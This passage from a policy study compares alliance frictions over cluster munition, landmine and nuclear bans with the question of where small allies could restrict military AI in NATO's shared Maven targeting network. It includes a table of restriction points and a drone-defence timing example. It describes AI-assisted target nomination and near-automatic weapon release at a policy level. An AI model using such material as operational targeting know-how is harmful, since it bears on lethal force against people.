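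Several governments at the talks shared these concerns, and the final text includes an interoperability clause, Article 21. It allows members, despite the basic prohibitions, to take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. Members still may not make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use the weapon themselves, or expressly request its use when they alone control the choice of munition. The article also requires members to discourage other countries from using it.

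Members still disagree about what the clause permits. The Cluster Munition Coalition counts at least 38 members and signatories that say it leaves the ban on assistance intact, while Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain say it can override the ban. France, the Netherlands and Spain accept joint operations but have not said which kinds of help they would allow. Members also disagree about whether an ally may store cluster munitions in a member's territory or carry them through it. At least 34 states say this is prohibited, while Australia, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Sweden and Britain say it is allowed.

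Australia and Canada wrote their reading of the Convention on Cluster Munitions into domestic law. Under Australia's 2012 act, forces from countries outside the convention may keep cluster munitions at bases in Australia and bring them in on visiting ships and aircraft. Canada's 2014 act protects Canadians who authorise a combined operation in which an ally may use the weapon. It also lets them ask the ally to use it, as long as Canada does not have exclusive control over the choice of munitions.

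Campaigners see this very differently. Human Rights Watch (2024) told that year's meeting of members that forbidden assistance includes transporting an ally's cluster munitions, helping to plan their use and agreeing to rules of engagement that allow them.

### How the rules worked in practice

The United States removed its cluster munitions from Norway and Britain in 2010, the year the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect, although Britain, unlike Norway, does not believe the convention forbids foreign stocks. There is no sign that either country lost any alliance access as a result. In these cases, a territorial restriction seems to have done the allies little harm, probably because the United States could store the weapons elsewhere and kept its bases.

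The position in other member states is less clear. The cables show that the United States also held stocks in Italy, Japan, Spain and Afghanistan, and it may still do so. Spain is among the 34 states that consider foreign stocks illegal. If the weapons are still there, Spain is in much the same position as Denmark was over its ports in the 1980s, because it has a public rule but nobody publicly checks whether it is followed.

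In December 2008, just after Afghanistan signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the State Department sent the Afghan government the US interpretation of Article 21. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2011), the United States read "military cooperation and operations" as covering the transit, storage and use of cluster munitions on a member's territory, which would let US forces keep using them in Afghanistan despite the ban.

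The coalition's survival in Afghanistan is weak evidence that the clause would hold under strain. Britain, Canada, Australia and other members of the convention fought there alongside the United States, so the war could have been the clause's hardest test. American aircraft dropped cluster bombs in the war's first months, but the last large-scale American use anywhere was in Iraq in 2003, before the convention took effect. The allies therefore did not face the choice the clause was written for.

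The war in Ukraine was a better test. Between July 2023 and October 2024 the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine. In July 2024 the German television programme Panorama reported that some of the shells had come from an American depot at Miesau, in western Germany, and crossed Germany and Poland on the way. A US Army spokesperson confirmed in writing that the depot stored them.

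Germany had destroyed its stockpile of cluster munitions, and its law implementing the convention forbids anyone to move them into, out of or through the country. Its foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, had said that Germany opposed sending them to Ukraine. After the broadcast, the defence minister and other officials said they could not confirm that the weapons were in Germany and did not know whether any had passed through. But the US Army spokesperson said that the German armed forces received documents listing the contents of shipments from Miesau.

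The agreement governing American troops in Germany appears to treat stocks on their bases as outside German jurisdiction and control, according to another Human Rights Watch (2024) account. This may explain how the weapons could lawfully be stored at Miesau, but it does not so easily explain how they could lawfully cross the rest of the country. The Cluster Munition Coalition had counted Germany among the states that considered transit illegal, but removed it from the list. Germany did not try to stop the shipments, so the episode does not show how Washington would have responded if it had.

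Leaders of at least 22 countries, including convention members Britain, Canada, Australia, Norway and Spain, publicly voiced concern about the American transfers of cluster munitions. None appears to have faced consequences for objecting, and none changed American policy. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a $256 million deal under which Türkiye, which is not a member of the convention, would sell Ukraine rocket launchers and American-made cluster munitions, including 47,000 artillery shells, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

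### Does the clause empty the ban?

Campaigners object that Article 21 lets a member help its ally do what the member itself has renounced. Human Rights Watch's question-and-answer paper on the clause, *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, argues that countries will never eliminate the weapon if members may assist with its use during joint operations. The Cluster Munition Coalition argues that a convention cannot sensibly order members to discourage a weapon and also let them encourage it. Campaigners can also point to talks around the convention's second review conference in 2020 and 2021, when Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and Lithuania cited Article 21 to argue against an unequivocal condemnation of new use.

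A Canadian officer gave his country's parliament the usual reply, calling Article 21 a "necessary transition provision" that let states such as Canada join the convention while they still had to work with countries outside it (transcript on openparliament.ca). He argued that many fewer countries would have joined without the clause.

Nobody can know what the negotiations would have produced without Article 21, but the ban on use by members' own forces has been very effective. Human Rights Watch (2026) found no verified use of cluster munitions by any member since 2008. By 2023 members had destroyed nearly 1.5 million of them, containing more than 179 million small bombs. Article 21 weakened the duty not to assist, and Germany's duty to keep the weapon off its territory was weaker still. A government that mainly wants its own soldiers to stop using a weapon has therefore lost little through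 Article 21, but one that wants no part in an ally's use of it has lost a good deal.

The vague wording helped allies agree in 2008, but it also causes problems for the governments that rely on it. An officer in a joint headquarters may one day need to know exactly what the clause allows. In June 2025 a member of Britain's House of Lords asked whether the clause would survive a legal challenge, according to Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention*. The peer mentioned Russian "lawfare", the use of courts as a weapon, and a 2010 study by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School that found the ban on assistance applies at all times.

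### The American campaign against the nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons grew out of conferences on the effects of nuclear war, the first of which Norway hosted in 2013. On 17 October 2016, a week or so before the UN General Assembly voted on starting negotiations, the United States told its NATO allies in a paper that such a treaty was "fundamentally at odds" with the alliance's policies on deterrence.

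According to ICAN (2016), the campaign that promoted the treaty, the paper asked allies to vote no and "not to merely abstain", and to stay away from any talks that followed. Every NATO member voted no except the Netherlands, which abstained. ICAN presents the other members as heeding the paper, but some would no doubt have voted no anyway, since their own defence plans relied on nuclear weapons.

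According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the US paper warned that a nuclear ban could create legal obstacles to joint nuclear planning and to carrying nuclear weapons through allied territory, airspace or waters. It also warned that the treaty could affect countries that never joined, and could have an impact even before it took effect, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016). Campaigners pointed out that Washington was calling the treaty meaningless without the nuclear powers while also predicting serious consequences from it.

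The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend the negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Dutch parliament had urged its government to take part, and the country was also about to chair a meeting on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. In July 2017 the Dutch delegation called for a vote on the finished text and cast the only vote against it. Its representative said that the treaty conflicted with the country's NATO obligations, lacked adequate verification and undermined the NPT, according to Chatham House (2021).

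On 20 September 2017, the day the nuclear ban treaty opened for signature, NATO's members jointly declared that they could not support it. Rose Gottemoeller, then NATO's deputy secretary general, called such statements rare. Some members have since attended meetings of the treaty's parties as observers while insisting they will not join, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NATO and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*.

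### Sweden under pressure

Sweden, which was not yet in NATO and so had no American guarantee to lose, voted for the treaty text in July 2017. At the end of August, Swedish newspapers reported that Jim Mattis, the American defense secretary, had written to his Swedish counterpart, Peter Hultqvist, to warn against signing. They said the letter indicated that signing could endanger cooperation between the two countries' defense industries (Defense News, 2017) and directly affect Sweden's relationship with NATO. The Daily Herald reported that NATO's secretary general also said Sweden's cooperation with the alliance could weaken.

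The warnings over the nuclear weapons treaty threatened Sweden's trade in conventional military equipment and its training with NATO forces, though neither depended on nuclear weapons. This resembled the American treatment of New Zealand.

The Swedish government was already divided. Foreign Minister Margot Wallström thought the country could sign and still meet its defence commitments. Hultqvist reportedly disagreed, and the prime minister said little, according to RUSI's *Sweden’s Choice*. In October 2017 Wallström ordered an inquiry into the consequences of signing. The diplomat Lundin (2019) delivered it as *Utredning av konsekvenserna av ett svenskt tillträde*. Later in 2019 Sweden announced that it would not sign, and in 2024 it joined NATO. The letter strengthened Hultqvist's side of the argument, but it is uncertain whether it changed the outcome, because Sweden was also growing more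 worried about Russia and moving closer to NATO for its own reasons.

The United States kept campaigning against the treaty after it opened for signature. In October 2020, when the treaty was close to the 50 ratifications it needed to take effect, Washington wrote to countries that had ratified it and urged them to withdraw, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020). When Australia moved from opposing the treaty to abstaining in a UN vote in 2022, the American embassy in Canberra said that ratifying it "would not allow for U.S. extended deterrence relationships", Common Dreams (2022) reported. Extended deterrence is the promise to protect an ally with American nuclear weapons.

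### Why the nuclear ban met more resistance

Allies could join the Convention on Cluster Munitions partly because the United States could manage without their help in using the weapons. It last budgeted money for new ones in 2007, a year before the convention, and its last manufacturer stopped making them in 2016. The US Army is developing replacements, some of which may still fall under the ban. A Norwegian soldier without cluster shells can still fight beside Americans who have them, but an ally that outlaws nuclear weapons rejects one of the ways the United States has promised to defend it.

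The ban would also have disrupted existing arrangements, because the United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries and the treaty forbids its members to host them. Chatham House doubted that a member of the treaty could stay in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. Its analysts expected other allies to heavily penalize any NATO member that considered joining the treaty, including on matters unrelated to nuclear weapons.

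In 2008 Washington could not stop its allies from banning cluster munitions, so it worked to shape the text, and Britain, Canada and Australia were at the talks to argue for the interoperability clause that became Article 21. In 2016 it told its allies to stay away from the talks on a nuclear ban. Nearly all of them did, and the resulting treaty banned assistance and had no similar clause. The boycott helped to produce a treaty that allies would find hard to join. That may have been acceptable to Washington, which wanted no allied members, but it left a government like Sweden's with less room for compromise.

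Supporters of the treaty argue that it is compatible with an alliance. *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016), by the Dutch peace group PAX, said that members could still take part in general defence operations. Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School argued on legal grounds in *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2018) that Sweden should join as soon as possible. Norwegian legal scholars reached a similar view of NATO membership, pointing to Norway's long-standing limits on nuclear-armed ships, but conceded that some allies would probably see joining the treaty as a breach of solidarity. The legal argument may well be sound, but it does not answer Chatham House's prediction about what allies would do.

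The Philippines offers some evidence that a member of the nuclear ban treaty can keep a working alliance. Its constitution rejects nuclear weapons, and it has a defence treaty with the United States. An American task force operates on Luzon, its largest island, with missiles that could strike Chinese targets in a war. Davis Ellison's *At cross purposes* (European Leadership Network, 2026) cites the Philippines and New Zealand as proof that some allies can reconcile the two commitments. New Zealand is the weaker example, because its American guarantee has been suspended since 1986. The Philippines never took part in NATO's nuclear planning and has not challenged visiting American forces over their weapons. It shows that an ally can join the ban and keep its guarantee if the alliance relies on conventional forces. Ellison accepts that a NATO member would have to leave the Nuclear Planning Group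 and give up any American bombs on its soil.

### The states that left

Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention on 6 March 2025, becoming the first country to leave any of the five treaties that ban an entire class of weapon. It had announced its decision in July 2024 and given formal notice that September. It had never made, stored or used cluster munitions. In its notice, Lithuania cited Russia's wide use of them in Ukraine and the need for "a full spectrum of defensive tools".

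Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland all announced within a month that they would leave the landmine treaty. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025 and Finland on 10 January 2026. Poland was the last to leave, on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty* reported that Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, called Russia "the greatest long-term existential threat to Europe" and said his country needed every available means to defend itself and its NATO allies.

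A member must give six months' notice to leave the treaty, and its withdrawal does not take effect while it is at war. A government that thought it might need mines against Russia therefore had to leave while it was still at peace. Ukraine, which joined long before the Russian invasion, has tried instead to "suspend" the treaty during the fighting. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls this unlawful.

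American pressure explains little of these withdrawals. The United States had rejected both treaties from the start, yet all five states joined the landmine treaty, and Lithuania also joined the cluster munitions convention. Russia's behaviour then changed. None of the five said that Washington had asked it to leave, and many other allies wanted them to stay. At least 47 states expressed regret or concern about Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions convention, including Britain, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway. At least 22 members of the landmine treaty and the International Committee of the Red Cross criticised the withdrawals from that treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

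Doubts about the alliance may have added to the fear of Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that the announcements of March 2025 followed American suggestions that the United States might attach conditions to its promise to defend NATO members. This is Snyder's fear of abandonment, and it would give a frontline state a reason to want weapons it could use alone. But it cannot explain Lithuania's decision on cluster munitions, which came eight months earlier. By then the United States had been sending those weapons to Ukraine for a year, which may have made them look more useful and less disreputable. This is a guess, and Lithuania's notice does not mention any such influence.

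Fear of Russia does not explain everything either, since Norway also borders Russia and remains in both treaties. Norway may have less use for mines because its border is short and lies in the far north, while Finland's runs for about 1,300 kilometres.

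## How does AI tie allied forces together, and where would a restriction bite?

Military AI is mostly software, and allied forces increasingly run the same software on pooled data. A government that bans landmines, cluster shells or nuclear bombs can at least ask where those objects are, but a small state that wants to limit military AI has to decide where in the shared systems the limits would apply. That decision determines how much of the alliance's daily work the limits would interrupt.

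### The American network and NATO's

The Pentagon wants to connect the American services' sensors, headquarters software and weapons through Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. The services bought these separately, so analysts in an operations centre often read data off one screen and type it into another system. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes CJADC2 as a concept rather than a single system. The Pentagon began the effort in 2019 and added "combined" to the name in 2023, when it decided to include partner countries. CDAO's *CJADC2*, a web page of the Pentagon's AI office, describes quarterly experiments that include allies. New Zealand, still without its American security guarantee, belongs to a related Five Eyes project called Arcadia, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Forging the Digital Battlespace* (2026).

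The best-known software in this effort is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Small armies have an obvious interest in the staff savings Maven may offer. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that used more than two thousand people.

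NATO bought its own version of Palantir's Maven on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed, NCIA announced in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The allies had agreed to buy from Palantir without inviting other bids, and nine member countries were already using Maven, according to Rozouvan (2025), in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. By March 2026, NATO had installed the system at headquarters in Belgium and the Netherlands and was extending it to its other operational headquarters, a British admiral told Rozouvan (2026), in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*. He added that NATO was still "at the foothills of understanding what it can do". The system became fully operational on 22 June 2026, and a security board cleared it for NATO's classified network, NATO (2026) reported. It now has more than 10,000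 users.

### From a sensor to a weapon and back

The German tabloid BILD obtained NATO documents that describe a linked defence of the eastern border. The Next Web's *NATO is building an AI ‘Kill Web’ to stop a Russian attack* gives the example of a drone that spots a Russian armoured column.

The chain begins when the drone's video enters a network with data from satellites, radars, ground sensors and cameras covering the same area, anywhere from Finland to Romania. Many countries own these sensors. Unmanned Airspace's *Anduril demonstrates C-UAS/air defence digital data shield for NATO’s Eastern flank* reports that Anduril, an American arms company working on a related network, has suggested that a radar in Estonia could detect incoming aircraft and share the data immediately.

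The next step is fusion, in which software combines the feeds into a single map and checks them against each other. An officer in Belgium might see a symbol for the column on that map without knowing whose sensors found it. The American command in the Middle East was feeding 179 data sources into its Maven system in 2024, according to CSIS.

Computer-vision models nominate targets by searching the images for likely vehicles, and Maven draws a yellow box around each one. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft or guns that could strike each confirmed target, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Because a person makes the final choice, these functions count as decision support.

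A commander then chooses the target and the weapon, and in the American process a lawyer also advises on the consequences of various strikes. Defense One (2026) reported that Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, but argued that Maven had let targeting run faster than people could check it, and cited an accidental strike on a girls' school. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had helped American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in a few weeks of the war with Iran, and had cut some targeting work from days to seconds. Stanley runs the office responsible for both systems and was asking Congress for support, so he had no reason to dwell on errors.

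Once a target is approved, weapon release can now be almost automatic. A Palantir representative described software that sends a message over Link 16, a data link used by allied aircraft, to a plane's fire-control computer, so the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, adds that soldiers in trials approved targets on a phone or tablet. A Palantir executive said that the military customer decides how much of the process to automate, within the law.

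In the last step, developers retrain the models on data from earlier operations and update the software. Each new version changes what the system can find. Stanley described planned regional computing centres that would adjust models to local conditions, for example to recognise a region's equipment or the dialects in intercepted speech. NATO's Maven team works in cycles of days to weeks, whereas earlier NATO projects to connect allied networks took years.

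The table shows where three kinds of restriction would affect these steps. It assumes that the state's rule concerns autonomous weapons, except where an entry mentions decision support.

| Step | Own-force restriction | Territorial restriction | Assistance restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | No effect | Could keep out allied sensors that serve autonomous weapons | Limits which allied weapons may use national data |
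| Fusion | No effect, unless the rule covers decision support | Could keep out the servers that combine the data | Hard to apply once several countries' data merge |
| Target nomination | No effect, unless the rule covers decision support | Could bind allied staff working in the country | Stops national staff from nominating targets for allies' autonomous weapons |
| Human approval | Makes a person approve each use of national weapons | Could demand the same of allied units in the country | Stops national officers from setting allies' weapons to fire without approval |
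| Weapon release | Rules out national weapons that fire by themselves | Keeps allied weapons of that kind out | Stops refuelling, escorts or data links for such attacks |
| Retraining and updates | Makes the state test each new version of its own weapons | Could keep out allied computing centres | Withholds national data from the training of allies' weapons |

Treaty advocacy has no column because it changes nothing at any step until a treaty takes effect. A treaty like the one New Zealand's ministers agreed to seek in 2021 would apply mainly to approval and release, where it would also bind the ally if the ally joined.

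A restriction on approval and release by the state's own forces does not affect the first three steps, so its officers could keep working in allied headquarters much as before. A restriction on assistance is more troublesome because the later steps all depend on the data collected at the start, and a small state on the edge of an alliance may own sensors in places that no other member can cover. The US Navy had little interest in its port visits to New Zealand, but it would be quicker to miss a radar beside the Russian border.

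Fusion also makes it hard for a state to keep a promise not to assist. Suppose a state shares its radar data for warning but forbids allied autonomous weapons from using it. If that data makes the column's position on the map more accurate, the state has helped to aim whatever hits the column, unless the system records where each piece of data came from and what its owner allows. Retraining raises a similar problem without that remedy, because deleting a state's images does not remove what an ally's model has already learned from them.

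### Who controls the data, the models and the updates

NATO's Maven system records the conditions that countries attach to the intelligence they give the alliance. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, the American officers who lead the project explained that NATO staff build these conditions into the system. If a country marks a commercial image "not for targeting", a tag in the image's metadata can stop it from appearing in any targeting task. NATO previously relied on people to remember these conditions. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that the system also follows NATO's standards for security labels and for binding them to the data.

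This is close to an assistance restriction written in software, though it has gaps. An analyst who sees the image during another task could still look at the same spot with a different sensor. The tag also works only inside NATO's system. A country that passes data directly to the United States depends on American rules, and software there helps determine what the country gets back. Maven's Machine-Assisted Disclosure tool uses a language model to help staff search foreign disclosure policies, and the system sends releasable products to partner networks.

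Colonel Arnel David, the project's director, says that NATO owns its data, runs the system on its own servers and controls every revision. A Palantir strategist told SIGNAL Media that the alliance also owns the software. The AI models come from outside companies. NATO names the French firm Mistral and the American firm Meta, and plans to add others.

NATO owns a copy of the software but still depends on the company that writes it. That dependence became an urgent question in October 2026, after the disruption to Ukraine's Starlink service. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's European business, responded that "There are no kill switches" in Maven and that neither his company nor the American government could turn it off. Mosley has an interest in saying so, but David's description of NATO's servers supports him. Even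 so, Maven could fall behind if Palantir stopped sending improvements, and NATO would notice fairly soon because it is used to new versions every few weeks.

Suppliers also matter because their contract terms can limit how a military uses AI. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, powered the language functions of the Pentagon's Maven system. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred Claude's use in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which required Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. An ally that had relied on those terms to limit the American system would have had no say in their removal.

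NATO's 2021 AI strategy set out six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes people's ability to intervene or switch a system off when it misbehaves. The revised strategy of July 2024 aims to put the principles into practice, speed up the adoption of AI, and make allies' AI systems work together (NATO, 2024). A review board set up in 2022 serves as a forum for allies and helps to turn the principles into practice (NATO, 2022). None of the six principles bans any type of weapon, but traceability would still be useful to a government with an assistance restriction, because without it the government could not find out what became of its data.

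### Why a warship was easier to ban

New Zealand's 1987 law works because a port visit is a single event that the prime minister can approve or refuse, and because a ship's equipment is hard to change during the visit. Published specifications showed which American ships could carry nuclear weapons, though not whether any were aboard, and New Zealand could refuse any ship it was unsure about.

A ban on military AI would have no such moment. NATO's Maven team connected 15 systems to the platform in its first year, and military users were building their own applications on top of it, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). If the Netherlands wanted to keep AI-assisted targeting off its territory, it would have to decide whether that meant the screens at the NATO headquarters in Brunssum, Dutch radar data sent to a server in another country,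 or a Dutch officer logged in from abroad. Each answer would leave out something the ban's supporters probably cared about.

Inspection would not help much either, because a changed setting or a software update may allow an interceptor that needed a person's approval one day to fire by itself the next. An inspector looking at it on the runway would see no difference. Under "neither confirm nor deny", American officials knew whether a ship carried nuclear weapons but would not say. An American officer might honestly say whether a visiting drone was autonomous, but a later change to its software or settings could make that answer wrong within a month.

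A state could still restrict some physical objects. Stanley's regional computing centres would each draw more than ten megawatts, which is hard to hide, though he did not say whether any would be in allied countries. A host might refuse one because it could make the country a target, the reason New Zealand's Labour Party gave for refusing ships. Stanley told Congress that Iran attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in its war with the United States. But the Pentagon also plans small data centres in boxes that soldiers can move by truck, rail or ship, and a ban on those would be hard to enforce.

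### Twelve drones in ninety seconds

A rule that requires human approval hampers a defence most when there is little time. In an invented example, twelve attack drones will all reach an air base within 90 seconds, and national law requires a person to approve every shot. The one operator on duty needs 15 seconds to examine each drone's track, confirm that it is hostile and approve the shot. She can approve only six shots in that time, so six drones reach the base even if every interceptor hits.

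Suppose the law lets her make one decision for a group of drones flying together on the same course. Twelve drones in groups of four require three decisions. At 15 seconds each, she finishes in 45 seconds, and even if a group takes her twice as long as a single drone, she finishes just in time. But in the faster case she spends less than four seconds on each drone, and if the software has wrongly put a light aircraft in one of the groups, she approves shooting it down along with the drones.

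A different law might require approval only for attacks on people. The drones carry nobody, so the defences could fire at all twelve without waiting for the operator, and would be limited instead by the number of interceptors and how quickly they launch. The ship's guns that already shoot at incoming missiles would also stay legal. If a crewed helicopter flew in among the drones, the system would need the operator's approval before firing at it. The law would therefore depend on software that can tell a helicopter from a drone, and on somebody checking that it still can after each update.

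If a neighbour's radar detects the drones 90 seconds earlier, the operator has 180 seconds and can approve all twelve shots one by one. The strictest rule then becomes workable without any change in the law, but only while the neighbour shares its data. States that keep a person in charge of every shot are therefore likely to need allied networks more than states that automate.

The example also supports Miyaoka's objection to the idea that limits on a state's own forces would do an alliance little harm. If American aircraft are parked at the base, the six drones that get through threaten them too, and Washington might fairly ask why its host's law left half the attack unopposed. It would have much less reason to complain about a rule that restricted only attacks on people.

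### What AI does to trust between allies

In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) made an early case that AI would strain alliances. He argued that the data and resources needed to develop AI would make it harder for allies to share burdens and fight together. He also expected that faster combat would put pressure on allies' complicated decision-making processes and that adversaries would use AI to make allies distrust each other.

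Later evidence supports the point about data, although the obstacle was as much bureaucratic as technical. GAO found in 2025 that overly restrictive classification significantly hindered the sharing of command data, and the officials its auditors met knew of nobody working on a solution. A few months later, the DoD Inspector General (2025) reported that the United States was still sharing classified information with allies through separate networks. It concluded that these connections did not support the integration that CJADC2 was meant to achieve, and that the plan might not comply with existing rules on sharing information with foreign partners. This is mildly encouraging for a small state, because its restriction would be added to a system already full of national conditions, many of them American.

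NATO's purchase of Maven suggests a partial answer to Lin-Greenberg's worry about unequal resources. A small member that could never build such a system can use the alliance's copy, and companies from France, Germany, Finland and Britain have connected their products to it. But the members now depend on one American supplier.

His warning about speed still applies. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who leads AI work on the NATO project, told SIGNAL Media that "the human can only get involved when they have to". He was talking about cutting delay, and he also wanted people to keep enough control to change course in a losing fight. But allies traditionally use that delay to consult each other, and a government with an assistance restriction would use it to check what its staff were about to help with.

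Lin-Greenberg's discussion of mistrust focused on adversaries, but the mistrust in 2026 came from inside the alliance. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive for the Starlink disruption because it came after President Trump had demanded an end to strikes on Russian refineries. Nobody has proved such a motive, but the suspicion was enough to make Palantir's European chief give reporters his assurance about kill switches.

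### European refusals and replacements

Several European governments had doubts about Palantir before that. On 28 April 2026, Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, head of Germany's cyber command, confirmed that the German armed forces would not use Palantir's products for cloud services or military AI, according to The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*. He called it "inconceivable" to give a private company's employees access to the national military database. Mosley replied that customers decide whether Palantir staff take part, and that any who did would be security-cleared citizens of the country concerned.

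France has tried longest to build a replacement. It started a project called Artemis in 2017, after Palantir's earlier software had worked well in Afghanistan, and by some estimates had spent more than €120 million on it by 2024. The Wald Brief's sources in the French military say Artemis works and something like a real alternative to Maven should exist by 2027, but it cannot yet designate targets. In 2025 the armed forces abandoned another French data project and bought SitaWare, a command system from the Danish company Systematic. During a NATO exercise in 2026, the French army also tested its own system called Arcadia, which is unrelated to the Five Eyes project. A French general said the army was asking whether to "adopt Maven blindly" or look elsewhere.

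The Dutch House of Representatives has asked for an alternative to Palantir within two years, though the NATO command at Brunssum, in the Netherlands, uses Palantir's Maven. Poland, by contrast, signed a contract for Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*), valued at $300 million (Udinmwen 2026, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*). It did so because of the Russian threat, which also led it to leave the landmine treaty.

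The refusals have so far caused delays and added expense. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's work on modernisation, said in May that he knew of no real competitor to Palantir. But no country seems to have lost its place in the alliance by refusing. A German general commands the NATO centre that tested Maven in its exercises, and a French general at the alliance's military headquarters received the letter from NATO's technical agency certifying that the system met all requirements. Germany and France both declined the software for their national forces but kept working with it in NATO's.

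The comparison with Germany and France is only partly useful to a small state, because both are too important to NATO to be shut out lightly. They also objected to dependence on an American company, not to AI in targeting, which France was spending heavily to acquire. A small government that objected to the targeting itself would be asking its allies to accept more, and it could not afford a system like Artemis. It could still buy from a company other than Palantir. SitaWare comes from a country of six million people, and NATO has installed it across its own sites under a 2024 contract, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability* (2025).

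## What have small allies restricted so far, and has it cost them anything?

Small allies that object to autonomous weapons have mostly asked for a treaty, whereas Germany and France turned down a supplier. New Zealand, Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway all support international limits of some kind. None of the four has publicly barred an ally's autonomous weapons from its territory or forbidden its own staff to help with them. New Zealand has the fullest public record, partly because reporters and academics have repeatedly used its Official Information Act to ask the defence force what it is doing.

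### New Zealand's policy

On 16 November 2021, a Cabinet committee chaired by Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern settled New Zealand's policy. Ministers wanted a treaty to ban weapons too unpredictable or uncontrollable to use legally or ethically, and to keep the rest under enough human oversight throughout the weapons' life cycle.

Ministers left themselves some flexibility. They would support non-binding guidelines and declarations in the meantime, and would work mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, but also in any other credible forum that emerged. One reason they gave for new rules on autonomous weapons was "to enable the realisation of their potential military benefits". Disarmament campaigns rarely seek rules for that reason, but the wording suits a country whose partners are building these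 weapons.

The decision only sets out what diplomats should seek abroad, so it does not bar American ships carrying autonomous weapons from Auckland or limit what New Zealand officers may do in an allied headquarters.

The National-led coalition that replaced Labour in 2023 reaffirmed the policy in 2024, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Early that year New Zealand also endorsed a voluntary American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The ministry describes such initiatives as interim steps towards binding rules. The ministry set up a working group of officials and outside experts in 2022, but the group's meetings are "currently paused".

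New Zealand has been more welcoming towards military AI in general. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, its 2025 submission to the UN, the government wrote that its forces intended to pursue AI to improve their operations and maintain interoperability with partners. It insisted on human control over nuclear weapons until states abolish them, but proposed no limit on AI decision support.

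The defence force had little to restrict at the time. In a June 2025 letter to a member of the public, the New Zealand Defence Force (2025) said its only autonomous weapon was the Phalanx, a gun that has defended some of its navy's ships at close range for decades. It had no broad policy on AI because it was using AI only for research, such as processing sensor data. The Phalanx is presumably one of the existing systems that ministers called acceptable in 2021. A general ban on autonomous weapons would have removed it from the navy's ships.

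### The warning about exercises

In August 2021, three months before the Cabinet decision, University of Canterbury academics Jeremy Moses, Geoffrey Ford and Sian Troath, writing for RNZ (2021), argued that if New Zealand led a movement to regulate or ban autonomous weapons, it could lose its place in joint exercises where partners tried them out. The United States and Australia were investing heavily in AI and robotics, largely so that their forces could coordinate better in battle. The three doubted that New Zealand's foreign and defence ministries would risk more discord with partners who already wanted a firmer line on China. They also expected objections from New Zealand companies whose robotics or computer vision might end up in foreign weapons.

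The fear was reasonable, since the Americans had cut exercises first in 1985. But New Zealand's forces have since joined the kind of trial the academics had in mind. The best known is Project Convergence, a series of US Army experiments in linking allied sensors, headquarters and weapons. At the exercise in California in March 2024, an F-35 fighter with AI-driven sensors passed targeting data instantly to an attack drone, according to RNZ's *NZ joins US military exercises deploying AI for 'kill chains'* (2024). New Zealanders also took part in smaller American exercises, held every three months, to connect the allies' targeting networks, which the defence force publicised less.

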